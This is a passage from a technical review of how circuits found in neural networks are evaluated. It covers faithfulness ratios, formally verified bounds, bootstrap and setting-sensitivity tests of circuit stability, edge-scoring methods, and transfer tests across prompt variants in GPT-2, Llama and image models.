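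Agreement on errors also rose when the researchers used patching instead of mean ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%. The loss in right answers is less certain. On a further 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 percentage points, above the limit of 0.5 that the researchers had set for the search. The circuit is also more than three times as large as before, which makes it harder to understand.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object. In the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would read if the object were a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. Much of the effect passes through the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they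 copied only the changed signal from those heads into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

In another route, five heads in the first layer alter the model's representation of the right name, which makes the name harder for the name movers to retrieve. Copying this change alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These results fit uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's observation that the circuit's performance depends on the object. In the original explanation, the object plays no part in the choice between the names, and on most prompts its influence is too small to change the answer. Nobody has identified which property of the object matters.

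### When a terrible ratio is harmless

Normalised faithfulness can also be calculated for a single input, but the scores are sometimes extreme. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit whose score on one verb-agreement prompt differed from the ideal value of 1 by about 80. They argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless because they come from dividing by a number close to zero.

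They divide the circuit's change in score between the counterfactual and the real prompt by the model's change. Suppose the changes on two prompts are:

| | Circuit's change | Model's change | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.80 | 4.00 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Total | 4.35 | 4.05 | 0.30 | 1.07 |

The circuit is off by only half a point on the second prompt, but the ratio is 11 because the model's change is so small. Averaging the two ratios gives (0.95 + 11) / 2 = 5.98, which makes the circuit look very poor, but dividing the circuit's mean change by the model's gives 4.35 / 4.05 = 1.07, which makes it look good.

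The ratio of the means is a weighted average of the individual ratios, where each prompt's weight is its share of the model's total change. Prompt 1 has a weight of 4.00 / 4.05, or 98.8%, and prompt 2 has the remaining 1.2%. Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of the means because it is less affected by prompts where the model's own change is small. It also fits methods such as EAP-IG, which average each edge's scores over all the inputs.

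Their experiments support the explanation. The ratios still varied enormously when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, which suggests that the variation doesn't arise only because a circuit chosen for its average performance suits some prompts better than others. The worst ratios tended to occur on prompts where the model's change was small, although the absolute difference between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts.

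The circuit's error doesn't shrink in proportion to the model's change because the many weak edges outside the circuit account for a larger share of the total when the change is small. Wu and colleagues found that when the change is larger, the highest-scoring edges contribute much more but the others contribute only slightly more. Leaving out the weak edges therefore distorts the ratio more on a prompt with a small change. These patterns mostly held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, although many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant, and some results for the greater-than task went against the trend.

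Single-prompt ratios are also unstable as a circuit grows. For the verb-agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.27 of the ideal value, but larger circuits did far worse before the score improved again. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence. Wu and colleagues also report the worst score among circuits of the chosen size or larger, so that a lucky match doesn't make a small circuit look good.

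Their argument is convincing for ratios, but it doesn't apply to every failure described here. KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's change in score, so small denominators can't explain its long tail. They also can't explain why the IOI circuits fail to reproduce the model's errors, because agreement depends only on which answer ranks first.

In IOI, harmless ratios and missed errors can even occur on the same prompts. When the counterfactual uses a third name, the model's average logit difference on it is close to zero, so the model's change on a prompt is roughly its logit difference there. For many of the model's errors, that difference is small and negative. If the model's change is −0.3 and the circuit's is 0.7, the ratio is −2.3, but the prompt has almost no effect on the ratio of the means. The circuit's logit difference is only one point away from the model's, but the circuit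 gives the other answer.

When a ratio is extreme, an evaluator can distinguish these cases by checking the absolute difference and the chosen answer. If the difference is small and the answer is the same, the evaluator can ignore the ratio. If the answer has changed, the circuit has failed to explain that prompt, however small the denominator. The ratio of the means is still a sensible summary of the whole dataset, as long as it is reported with the share of matching answers. Errors can cancel in this ratio, as in any average, so a circuit that is two points too high on one prompt and two points too low on another can score a perfect 1.

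### Proving a bound for every input in a region

Testing a sample of inputs can't rule out that the circuit does poorly on an input between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) covers every input in a continuous region by using neural network verification, a set of methods for proving mathematical statements about a network's outputs.

For image classifiers, the region contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a test image by at most a small radius. The statement to prove is:

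|model's score − circuit's score| ≤ δ, for every image in the region

The score is the logit of the correct class, and δ is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses.

A network with one input and two units shows how a circuit can match the model at one input but differ from it at nearby ones. The network's output is max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and the circuit keeps the first unit and sets the second to zero. At x = 0.95 the second unit outputs zero anyway, so the circuit matches the model exactly. For x from 0.65 to 1.25, the input to the second unit, x − 1, runs from −0.35 to 0.25, so the circuit and the model differ by at most 0.25. This proves that the circuit stays within a tolerance of 0.3 over the whole range. It fails at a tolerance of 0.1, because at x = 1.2 the difference is 0.2.

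A verification program does this for a whole network. Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both, so the program can bound the difference between their outputs. The program calculates a range of possible values for every unit, layer by layer. These ranges become less precise with each layer, so if the final bound is too loose, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. It either proves that the difference stays within the limit, finds an image that breaks the limit, or runs out of time without an answer.

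To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and try removing its components one by one, working back from the last layer. They remove a component only if the program can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. They compared this with a version that checks the tolerance only on the test images themselves. Both versions replaced removed components with zero. Each circuit had to work for three images, and the next table shows the averages over at least 100 such groups per dataset:

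| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Size of ordinary circuit | Size of proven circuit | Time for proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

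All the proven circuits held throughout the region, which follows from how the method selects them, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average, and the search with proofs took between 2,000 and 18,000 times as long.

The comparison overstates the advantage of proof because the ordinary search tested circuits on only the three original images. Hadad and colleagues call this search sampling-based, but it didn't sample altered images from the region. A search that did might have found more robust circuits with a fraction of the computation, though without a guarantee.

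The percentages also depend heavily on the radius and on what counts as a match. On MNIST, the share of ordinary circuits that held fell from 46% at a radius of 0.005 to zero at 0.05. At the larger radius, the proven circuits grew to an average of 28.8 neurons, most of the network. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the top class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of ordinary MNIST circuits held at the standard radius, compared with 19% under the logit rule. So many circuits that break the logit limit still pick the same class by a comfortable margin. Conversely, a circuit could stay within the traffic-sign limit of 5 logits and still predict a different sign.

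The same technique can test the choice of replacement values. In this version, the image given to the circuit stays fixed, and the removed components can take any values they would have on images in the region. Depending on the dataset, 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed. These figures exclude tests where the program ran out of time, which happened in 31% of the CIFAR-10 tests.

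In ordinary tests, adding edges can worsen a circuit's score, as it did for Wu and colleagues' verb-agreement prompt. Hadad and colleagues show that this can't happen to a circuit proven to have both properties if the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region and the proof also covers every mixture of those values. The proof then already allows for whatever a component outputs when it is put back. Under these conditions, the one-by-one search also ends with a circuit that would lose the guarantee if any component or group of components were removed.

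For now, the method works only on small networks. The four classifiers and regression models in these experiments had between 8 and 72 components that the search could remove, while GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. Exact verification is intractable for large networks in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues report that current programs can verify some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are still a major challenge.

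Language also poses a problem that faster programs won't solve, because most points close to a word's vector don't correspond to any word, whereas a slightly altered photo is still a photo. A proof about the region around "drink" wouldn't necessarily cover "necklace". Even for images, each proof applies only to the neighborhoods of the three images used to find the circuit, so an evaluator still needs to test a sample of other images to estimate how well the circuit works on the rest of the dataset.

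## Repeating circuit discovery on fresh samples and other settings

Researchers find a circuit by running a method on a sample of prompts, and another sample might have led them to a different circuit. Scoring the finished circuit on more inputs doesn't test for this. An evaluator has to repeat the discovery on new data and with other reasonable settings.

### How small changes in scores produce different circuits

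Méloux and colleagues stress that a circuit is an estimate, because methods such as EAP-IG average each edge's effects over a sample of inputs and then select the top edges.

Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small and found that these effects varied across inputs by about half their mean. Gradient estimates of the same effects varied by more than their mean.

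Averaging reduces this variation. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. That is accurate enough to recognize a strong edge, but the selection rule has a hard cut-off, and many edges can have scores close to it. Take a rule that keeps the top three of these five edges (the numbers are invented):

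| Edge | Average score, first sample | Average score, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.29 | 0.28 |

No score changes by more than 0.02, but the first circuit is A, B and C, and the second is A, B and D. If the method also removes dead ends, as Wu and colleagues' method does, losing one edge can also remove others that connected to the rest of the circuit only through it.

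### Running a bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much the circuit depends on the sample, using only the data the evaluator already has:

1. Start with the original dataset of N prompts and their counterfactuals.
2. Draw N of these pairs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some pairs will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run the whole discovery method on the new sample without changing any settings.
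4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. Calculate the Jaccard index for every two circuits (100 circuits make 4,950 comparisons), and report the mean and the spread.
6. Report how often each edge appears.

Repeating circuit discovery 100 times doesn't have to take 100 times the computation. With counterfactual patching, an edge's score on one input doesn't depend on the other inputs, so the evaluator can compute and store the scores once, then repeat only the averaging and selection.

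The Jaccard index is a stricter measure of overlap than the fraction of edges two circuits share. If two circuits of 100 edges each share 60, they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different edges, so the index is 60/140 = 0.43. To reach 0.8, they must share about 89 edges (89/111 = 0.80).

Step 6 matters because very different situations can produce the same index value. An average of about 0.43 could mean that 60 edges appear in every circuit while the other 40 keep changing, which gives researchers 60 edges they can rely on. It could also mean that the method picks 100 edges at random from a pool of about 167, so that each edge appears in only 60% of circuits and none is reliable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studied image models, sorts edges into stable (in more than 90% of runs), borderline (50–90%) and unstable (less than 50%).

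The mean index can also hide a split between two circuits. If half of the resamples give one circuit and the other half give one that shares no edges with it, the mean is about 0.5, although the method finds only two circuits. Something like this may happen in GPT-2 small, where Méloux and colleagues saw several peaks in the distribution of the index.

### How much the circuits changed

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model from Meta. Their selection rule started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and raised the number, up to 2,000, until the edges formed a path from input to output. They compared circuits from bootstrap samples, newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The error in this table is the share of inputs on which the circuit's prediction differed from the model's:

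| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
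| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% | 6% |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% | 77% |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% | 74% |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 44% | 30% |

The paraphrase average leaves out verb agreement. Over the five rows that have all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks because, with the default settings, its verb-agreement circuit had a single edge. One edge can form a path from input to output only by connecting them directly, skipping every attention head and MLP. A direct connection is enough for prompts such as "The worker", where the last word determines the verb. Most of the other circuits were also tiny, and the outputs of the Llama circuits for verb agreement differed from the model's on about three quarters of the inputs.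 These results show that the method is unstable when it produces very small and often inaccurate circuits, but it may not be unstable when it produces circuits with hundreds of edges.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a tentative standard, a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. In the bootstrap column, only the one-edge circuit meets it. The standard is harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 6/8 = 0.75, which fails, while a 100-edge circuit can have 11 edges replaced and still pass. An evaluator should report the circuit's size and error next to the index.

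### Does the bootstrap exaggerate?

Surprisingly, circuits were less stable across bootstrap samples, which only reuse prompts from one dataset, than across entirely new datasets. The original dataset may be part of the reason. On IOI, the Llama circuit from that dataset had an error of 65% before any resampling, almost the same as the 66% under the bootstrap, while the newly generated datasets gave 15%. The high error therefore seems to come from the original dataset. But on greater-than, where the errors were similar, the bootstrap circuits still overlapped less than those from new datasets.

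Repeated prompts may also contribute. A given prompt has about a 63% chance of appearing in a bootstrap sample, so a sample of 1,000 contains only about 632 different prompts. An edge's average score varies about as much across these samples as it would across fresh samples of 1,000. But the repetition can still affect which edges pass a cut-off, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the original sample.

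If the cut-off is two standard errors in either direction, an edge with no real effect would pass by chance in about 5% of fresh samples. It would pass in about 16% of bootstrap samples, averaged over the original samples the evaluator might have started with. Weak edges can therefore enter and leave bootstrap circuits too often.

Resampling can also have the opposite effect, making circuits look more alike than circuits from fresh data would. If chance made a weak edge look strong in the original sample, the circuits from most resamples will include it. The bootstrap index is therefore only a rough guide, and it may not err on the side of caution.

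Statisticians have the same problem when they use resampling to measure how reliably a method selects variables for a regression model. Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, compared the bootstrap with subsampling, which draws a smaller sample without repeats. Only subsampling gave selection frequencies that converged on the right values as the dataset grew. They didn't study neural networks, but the result is a good reason to check a circuit's edge frequencies with subsamples too. For tasks like IOI, where a template can generate as many prompts as needed, fresh datasets are the better test.

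### Changing the settings

Researchers using the same prompts can still choose different ways to score edges, combine scores or replace activations. Méloux and colleagues varied these settings and compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit. For Llama Instruct on IOI, the least similar circuit shared only one edge with the median circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.071. The two circuits had six and nine edges, yet both had an error of 69%.

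The index can be low even when one circuit contains the other. In the other Llama model, one setting produced an IOI circuit of 448 edges, and its index with the median circuit of seven edges was 0.016. That is the maximum for circuits of these sizes (7/448), so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one. When sizes differ, the evaluator should also report what share of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one.

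*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested many more combinations of settings on IOI in GPT-2 small. The settings included the scoring method, the replacement, the counterfactual, the faithfulness metric, the size threshold, the wording and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size, because the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges. According to Mahale's counts for each size, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs. The overlap in those pairs could be at most 4%, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

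A smaller disagreement between circuits remains after controlling for size. Mahale also recorded whether each circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Circuits of the same size differed in this respect in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching sizes. All of the differences were among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, since the larger circuits all lay mainly in the same group of layers.

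The choice of prompt sample made little difference compared with the other settings. Mahale summarized each circuit by its main location and size class, and these summaries differed in 73.2% of pairs. Using the same faithfulness metric lowered this to 59.4%, while using the same prompt sample lowered it only to 73.1%. The sample may still matter, because the other six settings still varied and could cause disagreement by themselves. But two teams can't expect to get the same circuit just by sharing their prompts.

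Méloux and colleagues also replaced the counterfactual prompts with random noise in the word vectors of GPT-2 small. Stronger noise generally made the circuits less accurate and less alike. Above a strength of 0.5, the circuits became more alike but matched the model poorly, so stability alone can't show that a setting is good. The researchers suggest a strength of about 0.2 as a starting point for stress tests on this model, because it reveals unstable circuits without greatly increasing their error.

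Researchers can look for edges that remain in the circuit across many settings instead of choosing one setting. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by the share of pruning thresholds at which it remains in the circuit. A score of 1 means that the edge remained at every threshold the researchers tried, but it doesn't show whether the edge would remain if the prompts or the replacement changed.

### A more accurate way to score edges

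Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the variation between samples by changing the scoring formula. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), replaces the integrated gradients in EAP-IG with a related quantity called conductance.

Both methods move the input from the counterfactual to the real prompt in K equal steps. Let a₀, a₁, …, a_K be the values of one activation along the way, and let g₀, g₁, … be the gradients of the task score with respect to that activation at the start of each step. The two scores are:

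| Method | Score for one activation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K |
| Conductance (CEAP) | g₀ · (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ · (a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1} · (a_K − a_{K−1}) |

An edge usually carries many activations, so both methods add up the activations' scores. Integrated gradients weights every gradient equally, while conductance weights each gradient by how much the activation changed during that step.

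The difference matters when an activation moves unevenly. In this example, the output is the sum of what two edges contribute:

| Step | Edge 1: activation | Edge 1: gradient | Edge 2: activation | Edge 2: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 |

Edge 1 raises the output by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and edge 2 raises it by 3. Conductance gives them these scores. Integrated gradients gives edge 1 a score of 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 and edge 2 a score of 3 × 1 = 3, so it wrongly ranks edge 1 higher. Edge 1 moved mostly while the gradient was zero, but integrated gradients is calculated as if it had moved evenly.

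Wu and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that integrated gradients lacks a property they call additive order preservation. The property applies when the output is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, the first should get the larger score, ignoring signs. Conductance satisfies this because its score for a branch in such a sum equals the exact effect of patching that branch. In a real network, however, later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones in more complicated ways, so the guarantee doesn't cover the whole model.

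To test stability, Wu and colleagues started with about 10,000 prompts per task and drew four samples of 1,000 without replacement. They found a circuit from each sample and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits, at a range of circuit sizes. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, treating each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The paper plots the results for each model and template but gives no overall figure for the gain.

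CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, though. In GPT-2 XL, they needed fewer edges to match the model on nearly all verb-agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. One possible reason is that the scores describe activations moving smoothly from one prompt to the other, while the faithfulness test fixes all excluded edges at their counterfactual values, so the remaining activations follow a different path.

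It is also unclear why CEAP is more stable. Wu and colleagues regard integrated gradients as a noisy version of conductance, but the theorem is about ranking edges correctly, not about variation between samples. A formula that made the same error on every input would consistently give a wrong circuit. Better ranking helps stability only if the errors differ from input to input, which is plausible, but these experiments don't measure it.

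The two methods take about the same computation for the same number of steps. Both used 200 steps in these tests, compared with five in the original EAP-IG experiments. Anyone who uses CEAP with a few steps should check whether it is still more stable.

### What better estimation cannot remove

A larger sample makes the average scores more precise, and *Seeing Through Circuits* found that stability rose steadily with dataset size. But a larger sample doesn't remove the differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with different templates led to different circuits under CEAP too. An evaluator can keep the share of each template constant across samples, but the result is still an average over prompts that the model may handle differently.

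More data also can't determine which replacement or metric to use. With enough prompts, two researchers using different settings could each get consistent results but find different circuits. If several circuits perform the task equally well, a stable method may keep returning the same one.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 across 100 classes of ImageNet photos. Its method combines results from 1,000 random deletions from the dataset, and the researchers ran it 40 times for each class. Those runs used different random deletions from the same data, so the figure shows that the procedure gives repeatable results on one dataset, but not how similar the circuits would be with newly collected photos.

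One benchmark entry in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) filtered out unstable edges, which can make a circuit more repeatable, but some of those edges may matter for particular inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges shared by circuits from different ranges of input were much more stable across three samples than edges specific to one range, which appeared in only one or two of the samples. An evaluator has to test a rare edge on more prompts of the same kind to find out whether it is noise or part of how the model handles those prompts.

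## Testing a circuit on other wordings and other kinds of input

A circuit can be stable across samples of similar prompts and still fail when the wording changes. A transfer test checks for this by finding a circuit on one kind of input and scoring it on another.

### How to run a transfer test

Rai, Geva and Yao ran transfer tests on four tasks in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Two of the tasks were IOI and addition. In the third, entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C. It should then complete "Box D contains the" with "key". In the fourth, sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names. The test has six steps:

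1. Write variants of the task that keep the rule linking the input to the answer but change one other thing. This can be the syntax (another word order), the complexity (more people or boxes) or the domain (letters instead of names).
2. Leave out any task that the model can't do reliably.
3. Find a circuit on each variant, using the same method and circuit size. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts per variant and kept the top 5% of edges.
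4. Score the circuits on separate test prompts (200 per variant), and calculate how far the transferred circuit falls short of the circuit from the target variant:

   shortfall = f(target variant's circuit) − f(transferred circuit)

Here f is the normalised faithfulness on the target variant's test prompts.
5. Estimate the noise. Draw two bootstrap samples of the target variant's test prompts, score that variant's circuit on both, and record the difference. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences. Do the same for the other variant, and use the larger value.
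6. Test both directions, and count a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the noise.

In one IOI variant, labels replace the names, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". On these prompts, GPT-2 small's label circuit scored 0.83 and its name circuit scored 0.56. The gap of 0.27 is far larger than the noise of 0.04, so the name circuit failed to transfer. The label circuit also failed to transfer to prompts with names, where it scored 0.60 and the name circuit scored 0.73.

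### Results for 136 pairs of variants

The researchers wrote 32 variants and compared 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

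Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

One of the largest gaps appeared when Qwen read a list of eight boxes. On prompts about the eighth item, the first-item circuit scored 0.27 and the eighth-item circuit scored 0.93. The first-item circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on the first seven positions, so the last position seems to be a special case. The eighth-item circuit did transfer to first-item prompts. The paper's main text lists the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but the full results list it as 0.80.

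Rai and colleagues suggest that when a circuit found on one variant works on another but not the reverse, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. But the circuit that fails to transfer may be poor even on its own prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from IOI prompts that name the receiver first scored 0.52 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit, but it scored only 0.59 on its own prompts. The noise estimate doesn't include variation from circuit discovery, because it redraws the test prompts but keeps the circuits fixed. An evaluator could measure that variation by finding several circuits per variant on different samples and comparing their scores.

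Some failures are also too small to matter. In the addition task, no transferred circuit fell more than about 0.03 short, but the noise was so low that two pairs still counted as one-way. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a shortfall would matter.

The rule also treats a higher score as better, even above 1, the score that matches the model's own behavior. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, which counts as a successful transfer. The circuit for lists of two scored 1.11 on the same lists, much closer to 1. On third-item prompts, the eighth-item circuit scored 0.96 and the third-item circuit scored 1.08. The test counted this as a failed transfer, although 0.96 is closer to 1, and the pair is one of the seven in which neither direction transferred. Comparing each circuit's distance from 1 would avoid both problems.

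The most convincing failures are those between names and labels in IOI, which occurred in both directions in all three models.

### One faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues also mixed prompts from two different tasks and looked for a single circuit. In Llama, the results for addition and entity binding were:

| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
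|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

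This can happen because the discovery method averages edge scores over the prompts. An edge that scores 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt averages 0.4 in an equal mix, which may be enough to select it. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them is large enough to contain two mechanisms.

With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. Even when IOI made up only 30% of the prompts in a mix with sequence completion, GPT-2 small's mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit from IOI prompts alone. But mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. With an older method that takes the gradient at a single point, Llama's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

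High faithfulness across a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt. A transfer test can reveal that it uses several, but only if the evaluator already knows how to divide the prompts.

### Grouping the prompts before discovery

To find a division automatically, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
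2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges into 20 numbers.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
5. Find one circuit per group and score it on held-out prompts from the whole dataset.

In GPT-2 small, this method divided a mix of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. The circuits for each task worked on that task's prompts and scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other task. When the researchers divided the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

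The seven groups may not correspond to seven mechanisms, because the number of groups depends on the rule used to choose it. For variants of a single task, the automatic rule produced too many groups, so the researchers set the number of groups to the known number of variants. Someone with a new dataset wouldn't know how many variants it contains.

Within a task, the results were less clear. For all seven pairs where neither direction transferred, the method put most prompts from the two variants into different groups. But the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants for only four of these pairs, and less clearly for a fifth. Random groups produced such a division for two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method didn't consistently do better than random grouping.

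The groups are therefore useful hypotheses about where the model's mechanism changes, but each one still needs a transfer test. Different wording can give prompts different edge scores even if the model then performs the same calculation. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

### Circuits for individual prompts

Some researchers avoid averaging by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the model's preference for the right name. For each attention head among them, they remove the contributions of earlier components until the head no longer attends to the word in question. The contributions they had to remove become edges of the circuit, and they repeat the process on the components that made those contributions. The method doesn't need a counterfactual prompt.

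The method also suggests why their IOI circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two families, one for each order of the names. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark the receiver, "Kelly", with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". A name mover uses this signal to find the answer. When the receiver comes first, this signal would point to the wrong person, and the name mover relies on more general cues about the sentence's structure. Franco and colleagues call the language model's descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

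They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others. The model reused many components across languages, but the signals between them often differed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits in one family work on prompts from another. When Rai and colleagues tested the two name orders in GPT-2 small, the giver-first circuit scored 0.55 on receiver-first prompts, close to the receiver-first circuit's 0.59. A circuit from one family can therefore work on another family's prompts, at least in one direction.

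Wu and colleagues found a more extreme separation in the verb-agreement task. They traced circuits for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within each group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

The position of the noun that determines the verb may explain the split. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is "parent", the last word, so the model already has the information at the position where it predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to move the information from "senators" to the last word.

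Wu and colleagues tested the circuit from each of these two prompts on the other. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, of which they shared 164. On the "parent" prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. The prompt's own circuit also favored the right form, by 0.07, but the "senators" circuit favored the wrong one by 0.22. On the "senators" prompt, the "parent" circuit still favored the right form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model. This is a single illustrative pair, so it doesn't show how often using another prompt's circuit reverses the answer.

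Overlap is not this low for every task. In small models trained on computer code, Wu and colleagues found average overlaps between templates of 0.21 to 0.45. They considered whether training a model with few nonzero weights would make it use one circuit for every template. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, so the model may just have been reusing the same parts for different purposes.

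Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Low overlap between the circuits for different phrasings isn't enough to show this, since one circuit could still work on many phrasings. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, circuits for addition worked almost equally well on "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?".

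### Why paraphrased datasets gave similar circuits

These low overlaps seem to conflict with the average of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found when they paraphrased prompts. But the studies compared different things:

| Study | Source of each circuit | Circuits compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Scores averaged over a dataset | Paraphrased datasets, averaged over two tasks and three models | 0.80 |
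| Rai and colleagues | Scores averaged over 600 prompts of one variant | Variants of the same task | 0.30–0.66 (averages by task, model and type of change) |
| Wu and colleagues, code models | A single prompt | Different templates | 0.21–0.45 (averages by task and model) |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 small | A single prompt | Two groups of verb-agreement templates | Almost 0 |

Averaging over a dataset can hide differences between templates. Suppose prompts with template A use edges 1 to 50, and prompts with template B use edges 51 to 100. The circuits for one prompt of each type share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0. But two datasets that each contain both templates in equal numbers can give the same 100-edge circuit, with an index of 1. Rai and colleagues' mixture experiment shows that discovery methods can combine mechanisms in this way.

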